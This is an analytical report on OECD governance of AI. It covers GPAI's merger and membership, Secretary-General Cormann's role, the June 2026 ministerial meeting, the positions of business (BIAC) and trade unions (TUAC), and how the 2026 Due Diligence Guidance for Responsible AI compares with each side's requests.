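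The concept note promises all members an "equal footing", with no distinctions "in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership. This promise is reflected in GPAI's own meetings, where a country outside the OECD has had a co-chair's place each year. India and Slovakia shared the chair in late 2024, the plan for 2025 gave one of the two places to Serbia, and GPAI (2026) lists ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs of the February 2026 Council meeting. The first Steering Group included sixteen governments, counting the EU. Two of them, India and Serbia, were from outside the OECD, which roughly matched non-OECD countries' share of the membership. The OECD was also arranging for citizens of all GPAI countries to be eligible for jobs in the Secretariat.

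GPAI's members are equal except where the partnership depends on the OECD. They approve GPAI's budget, but according to the concept note, this budget "will ultimately comprise a part" of the OECD's, which the OECD Council adopts. Non-OECD members such as India and Brazil can withhold consent from a budget in the Plenary, but they have no vote on how much money is available. The partnership also works under OECD rules of procedure, and a country that joins exchanges letters with the OECD.

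Countries outside the OECD have the least influence over the AI Recommendation itself. New GPAI members must adhere to it, but only the OECD Council can amend it, as it did in 2024 on a proposal from the Digital Policy Committee. Singapore can co-chair the GPAI Council but has no vote on the principles that GPAI promotes. Countries outside the OECD may consider this reasonable given the low fee and their say in the shared work, but they are on an "equal footing" much more in GPAI's meetings than in the system as a whole.

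### What the working party still decides

The merger left the working party with few decisions that are clearly its own. The Plenary now approves GPAI's programme and can declassify its reports, powers that used to be among the main ones a body of AI officials had at the OECD. AIGO continues to direct the Digital Policy Committee's own AI programme and support the OECD's AI standards, but the committee still has authority over it in both areas. Neither AIGO's published mandate nor the concept note reserves any final decision for it.

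The difference may be small in practice for most governments. All OECD countries belong to GPAI, and many probably send the same officials to both bodies. The working party matters most when OECD members want to discuss something among themselves before others have a vote, or when a question concerns the Recommendation. A future revision would most naturally start in the working party, then go to the committee and finally to the OECD Council, and it would not need the Plenary's consent.

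### Mathias Cormann's part

Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, became Secretary-General in June 2021. In July 2025 the OECD Council reappointed him for a second and final five-year term, from June 2026 to 2031. Mexico's ambassador had consulted the members for two months to establish a consensus, according to the OECD announcement.

Gurría had campaigned for governments to agree on the principles, which were already accepted when Cormann took over, and Cormann has mostly promoted their use. When ministers revised them in 2024, he called them a "global reference point for AI policymaking" in the OECD press release and stressed interoperability, the ability of different countries' AI rules to work together. The GPAI merger enlarged the organisation he runs, but the concept note describes it as the work of GPAI's members and staff and gives him no role in it.

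Cormann set out his priorities most fully at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. He said the OECD helps governments develop policies that are "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety" (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026). He began with growth, citing an OECD estimate that AI could add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity across OECD and G20 countries. He then said the OECD helps by tracking the technology and investment in it, classifying risks, comparing national policies, and coordinating governments through GPAI.

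Cormann said the monthly average of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Some of that increase could come from journalists paying more attention to AI, so it is weak evidence of how much more harm AI is doing. He also said about 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation. This is a measure of exposure to automation and not a forecast that those jobs will disappear.

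The day before the speech, the OECD had released an AI Index that governments can use to check their progress in carrying out the Recommendation. Cormann also promised an interactive toolkit of good policies from around the world. The GPAI Council met in New Delhi that same day, and its ministers named the toolkit among their priorities, along with data on computing capacity and analysis of AI agents. Cormann and the ministers were drawing on the same work programme, so it is hard to tell whether he was following their priorities or they were following his.

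He has more direct influence over money and management, although members still have to agree to the budget. The OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), issued under his own responsibility, lists clearer guidance on priorities for the whole organisation and a fund for projects that cut across committees. Committees must now submit plans for working together, and the Secretariat vets grants from private donors and non-member economies more thoroughly. These reforms are not specific to AI, but they are likely to affect AI work because it is spread over so many directorates.

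### What consensus allowed in June 2026

Ministers met in Paris on 3 and 4 June 2026 to discuss industrial policy, with Finland in the chair. Finland issued the OECD's *Statement of the Chair of the 2026 MCM* (2026) under its "sole responsibility", and the meeting produced no political statement in the name of all members. The chair's statement covers technology, the war in Ukraine, climate change, trade rules and industrial subsidies. Unlike the chair's statement of 2019, it does not mark which points every government agreed on.

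Its passages on AI are moderate. They support trustworthy AI in line with the AI Principles, call for human oversight and training for workers, and suggest closer co-operation against technology leakage. No public explanation shows which subjects prevented a joint text, and AI may not have been one of them. But governments must agree on everything in a broad statement, so a dispute over trade or climate can also prevent a common position on AI.

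The same meeting welcomed a new Council Recommendation on quantum technologies, according to the OECD (2026) press release. It also needed consensus, but it dealt with a single technical field and, like the 2019 AI Recommendation, did not require governments to settle their differences over trade first.

The AI work presented to ministers needed even less agreement. Ministers "noted" guidance for companies on responsible AI, a pilot version of the policy toolkit, and a report that maps AI capabilities to occupations. Noting a document acknowledges it without committing anyone to its contents. The day before the meeting opened, Costa Rica, Japan and the United Kingdom supported a separate event on the toolkit and on a revised reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's programme, *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists Cormann as opening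 the event and two of his senior staff as presenting the products. Ministers and officials from Uruguay and Thailand, which are not OECD members, were also due to speak. A few interested governments and the Secretariat can make considerable progress on this kind of work without a new legal text, but countries are then free to ignore it.

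## What business and trade unions do in the OECD's AI work

Only governments can adopt an OECD text on AI, but companies and trade unions take part in most of the work that leads up to one. They do so through two bodies that have advised the OECD since its early years. The business body, BIAC, which now calls itself Business at OECD, dates back to a 1962 Council Decision. The OECD describes BIAC's sole purpose as acting as a go-between for the organisation and business. Trade unions formed their body, TUAC, in 1948 to advise on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and it carried on when the OECD succeeded the organisation that had administered the aid.

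BIAC and TUAC owe their standing to the Council. Article 12 of the OECD's Convention allows the organisation to maintain relations with outside bodies and invite them to take part in its activities, on terms the Council sets. The two bodies may attend most committee and working-party meetings, comment on drafts and nominate members of expert groups, but they cannot vote on a text or block it. They also meet ambassadors and ministers. TUAC (2024), a statement that went to that year's ministerial meeting as a numbered OECD document, has a chapter on keeping humans in control of AI.

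Two other bodies have a similar role, but only in digital policy. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents civil-society groups, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) represents the engineers and organisations that develop and run the internet. All four bodies have observers in GPAI.

### How each side organises its AI work

BIAC had 46 member federations and about 30 policy groups in 2022, according to Keidanren (2022), the Japanese business federation and a BIAC member. People from companies and business associations serve in these groups alongside their ordinary jobs. BIAC's Digital Policy Committee, which has the same name as an OECD committee, handles AI. The BIAC committee meets online twice a month, and its members attend the OECD committee's two meetings a year as well as working parties and expert groups, according to Business at OECD's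 *Innovation and Technology* page.

Business at OECD's *2024 Policy Group Profiles* (2024) list two co-chairs and eight vice-chairs for this committee. Eight of the ten worked for large companies: Amazon, Deutsche Telekom, Disney, IBM, Microsoft, SAP, Telefónica and Walmart. One vice-chair, Barry O'Brien of IBM, also chaired a BIAC steering group on AI when its leadership was last documented. The profiles do not include that group among BIAC's main ones, and it is unclear whether it still meets. By 2026 Ulrik Knudsen of the IT company Netcompany was a co-chair of the committee. He spoke for BIAC at the GPAI Council meeting in New Delhi that February, according to Business at OECD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 business perspectives on advancing AI* (2026).

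TUAC has 59 affiliated national centres, the umbrella organisations to which unions belong, in 32 OECD countries, according to TUAC's *The way forward for the Guidelines* (2026). BIAC has members in all 38 OECD countries. TUAC's General Secretary, Veronica Nilsson, speaks for it on AI, and its policy staff work with the affiliates and international federations. UNI Global Union, which represents service workers, worked with TUAC on the 2019 AI Recommendation. TUAC is also in contact with unions in countries joining the OECD. In February 2026 it met Croatian unions and officials in Zagreb to discuss AI and other changes at work, according to TUAC's *Digitalisation digital economy* page.

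Both bodies get most of their money from their members. Their AI papers give no budgets, so their resources can only be compared in terms of people and organisation.

### Why business wants compatible and voluntary rules

Business at OECD (BIAC) accepts that AI needs rules. *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its paper on the subject, cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in which 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. BIAC regards low trust as one of the main obstacles to companies' use of AI, and wants clear accountability for everyone who supplies or uses a system.

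BIAC objects to rules that differ from country to country. A company that sells one recruitment system in ten countries may have to classify its risks, test it and document it in ten ways, even if all ten regulators have the same concern. BIAC argues that these differences raise the cost of trade and confuse users. It wants regulators to build on existing law, match duties to the level of risk, and support shared methods of measurement and documentation. Small firms could gain the most, since they have few staff for compliance, and BIAC asks for standard toolkits and special access to regulatory sandboxes for them. The argument is plausible, but BIAC doesn't estimate what overlapping rules cost, so readers can't easily judge how much companies would save.

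BIAC's support for voluntary reporting follows from the same concern. In February 2025 the G7 launched its reporting scheme for developers of advanced AI. The OECD had helped design the scheme with advice from leading developers. BIAC's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) welcomed a common format that makes companies' measures easier to compare while leaving each company free to decide what it shares. A voluntary scheme can start quickly and change as the technology does. But a developer with poor safeguards can stay out, and the public can then compare only the companies that chose to report.

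On competition, Business at OECD asked regulators to be "attentive but cautious", because early or rigid intervention could hold back innovation. On jobs, its 2026 paper concentrates on training. It mentions social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives) as one way for managers to build trust, but the only recommendation in its chapter on the future of work is for lifelong learning.

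### Why unions want consultation and bargaining

TUAC wants unions involved before an employer introduces an AI system, when the employer can still change or drop it cheaply. Once software that scores phone calls or sets shifts is installed, workers usually can't refuse it and keep their jobs, and training does little to help them. In slides for a forum in South Korea, Blake Harwell, a senior policy adviser at TUAC, asked companies to consult workers and build consensus before introducing new technology. According to TUAC, unions at a round table it co-hosted during an OECD ministerial meeting asked governments to require consultation on AI.

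Consultation leaves the decision with the employer, whereas collective bargaining can produce an agreement that commits both sides, for example on what data a monitoring system may collect. TUAC considers bargaining crucial for AI to improve jobs as well as productivity, and for workers to share in the gains. It acknowledges that too many workers have no collective agreement, so it also asks governments to make it easier to join a union.

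In its June 2026 paper, TUAC argues that companies and governments must not interfere with unionisation and must engage with unions on bargaining. It says this should apply even in countries that have not ratified the two conventions on these rights from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. TUAC also wants regulation that holds companies accountable.

Business and trade unions both favour talking to workers, but they disagree about whether an employer should be free to introduce an AI system if those talks end without agreement.

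### What the due diligence guidance asks of companies

Business and trade unions both contributed to the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). The Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved it on 26 January 2026. The OECD published it on 19 February, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The Working Party on AI Governance and the working party on responsible business conduct oversaw the project, drawing on an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society. According to the OECD foreword, BIAC, TUAC, CSISAC and OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, commented on the guidance.

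The guidance applies the older OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. Those guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, labour and the environment. They ask companies to carry out due diligence in six steps: adopt suitable policies, identify possible harms, prevent or stop them, check the results, report publicly, and help put right any damage. The guidance explains these steps for suppliers of data, computing and finance, for AI developers, and for ordinary businesses that use AI.

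How much a company should do depends on its part in the harm. In one scenario in the guidance, a company designs software to monitor workers' emails, camera footage and mood, and sells it to a warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union busting. The operator then uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The operator causes the harm, but the developer contributes to it, because its design made abuse likely and lacked safeguards, and it sold the software to a customer with a bad record. The developer should therefore stop contributing to the harm and help to repair the damage.

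In a second version, a university obtains the same software for research but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. This time the developer has not contributed to the abuse, because neither the customer nor the stated purpose gave it reason to expect any.

A company can also be directly linked to a harm that it neither caused nor contributed to. For example, the developer of a skin-cancer detector may buy labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from the labelling. The developer should press the supplier to improve conditions. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time become a contributor to the harm.

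### How the final wording compares with each side's requests

TUAC set out its objections in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* on the day the OECD published the guidance. BIAC's requests in the table come from its general AI paper of February 2026, not from comments on the draft.

| Request | Wording of the guidance | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| TUAC: concrete steps for specific risks to workers | A "risk-agnostic" approach, with some workplace examples | Partly |
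| TUAC: a role in monitoring risks and deciding on remedies | Unions may help monitor a company's processes, and affected people help to plan its response | Partly, as optional examples |
| TUAC: recognition of collective bargaining | Respect for the right to form and join unions, but no mention of bargaining | No |
| TUAC: compliance with the ILO's declaration on fundamental rights at work | Refers to a different ILO declaration, on multinational companies | No |
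| BIAC: compatibility with existing rules | A table for the first step alone links it to 18 other laws, standards and frameworks | Yes |
| BIAC: duties in proportion to risk | Effort depends on a company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm | Yes |
| BIAC: no compulsory disclosure of source code | Transparency need not include source code, unless the law requires it | Largely |

TUAC's complaint about the lack of detail is well founded. The OECD chose not to address risks one by one so that the text would stay "evergreen", but a company worried about software that sets an unsafe pace of work will find no specific instructions. OECD Watch, which had campaigned alongside unions for two years, also regretted the lack of a list of harms. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* still called the text a useful resource because it applies all six due diligence steps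 to AI and emphasises engagement with the people affected.

TUAC overstates its case when it writes that the guidance "makes no reference" to the risks that AI in the workplace poses to workers. The union-busting scenario describes such a risk, and the guidance lists recruitment and the management of workers among potentially high-risk uses. It also describes responsible AI as supplementing human work instead of automating it away. TUAC overlooks the passages on monitoring and planning when it claims that engagement stops at information and consultation. But those passages are practical examples that a company may decide do not suit it. A business that uses AI for operational decisions "may need to engage" with workers and unions, which is much weaker than the duty TUAC wants. Very large companies may also consult at a general level, because consulting on each of hundreds of systems might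 not be feasible.

BIAC's requests match the text better, but this is weak evidence that BIAC shaped it. The business paper came out on 12 February, after the committees had approved the guidance. The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises were already voluntary and set lower expectations for smaller firms, and governments have their own reasons to want compatible rules.

The guidance is voluntary but has some force. Governments that support the Guidelines run National Contact Points, offices that promote the Guidelines and handle complaints. A union can bring a case against a company, and the office offers mediation, publishes a final statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot order the company to do anything. In its June 2026 paper, TUAC complains of companies that refuse to engage in good faith or do not follow a contact point's recommendations.

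The OECD may still provide more detail on specific risks. It planned an online tool for mid-2026, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's contact point. OECD Watch expected online case models that apply the guidance to particular risks and users, which would give TUAC another chance to obtain the examples it did not get.

### Whether business has too much influence

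Business can assign more people to the OECD's AI work than unions can. BIAC's digital committee alone had ten leaders in 2024, most of them from companies that can pay staff to follow the OECD's work. Industry also had far more seats than unions in the 2018 expert group. The usual reply is that this imbalance makes no difference because only governments make the decisions.

Much of a text is settled before anyone is asked to approve it, so that reply is too simple. Business at OECD (BIAC) tells its members that its access to committees is "privileged and unique" and lets it contribute "at an early stage" of policy-making. BIAC has reason to exaggerate what it can do for its members, because it wants to keep them, but companies would be unlikely to send experts to meetings twice a month if they thought it made no difference.

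Access does not guarantee results, though. In Business at OECD's *BIAC contribution to the public online consultation on the draft recommendation* (2022), BIAC regretted that the latest draft recommendation on how governments should promote responsible business still ignored its comments from the previous April. Later that year, in Business at OECD's *Comments on the proposed changes to the OECD MNE Guidelines* (2022), it complained that it had too little time to review the changes. Short deadlines are probably even harder for a body with fewer specialists.

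Unions have had successes too. After the British contact point interpreted the Guidelines, TUAC asked the Investment Committee to clarify them, and it welcomed the answer as support for unions' part in due diligence (*OECD Confirms support for Trade Unions in Meaningful Due Diligence*). TUAC also welcomed the 2019 AI Recommendation for its commitment to a "fair transition" for workers through social dialogue (*OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a fair transition*). The Council's evaluators found that the business and union advisory bodies were both satisfied with their part in the digital committee's work.

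The need for consensus may matter more than how many people each side has, because it makes a sentence easier to keep out of a Recommendation than to put in. On work and AI, TUAC mostly wants to add duties, and BIAC mostly wants governments to be careful about adding them. The consensus rule would therefore favour business on these questions even if both sides had equal staff. It works against business when BIAC wants a new commitment, such as one to let data move freely across borders.

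A report for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, contains much of what TUAC could not get into the guidance. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution that a committee of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly adopted on 8 September 2026. The draft is meant for an enlarged Assembly that includes parliamentarians from OECD countries outside the Council of Europe.

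The draft calls on governments to assess the effects of workplace AI before it is introduced, with workers and their representatives taking part. It supports collective bargaining, including over how to share productivity gains, and opposes dismissals decided solely by an automated system. It also gives employers some of what they want, such as voluntary share schemes and respect for companies' freedom to set pay structures.

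The draft resolution shows that politicians from many of the same countries are willing to endorse collective bargaining over AI. They can do so more easily than OECD delegates because the Assembly decides by majority and its members do not have to carry out what they recommend. The resolution would not bind governments, and nothing in it shows that TUAC inspired the passages on collective bargaining.
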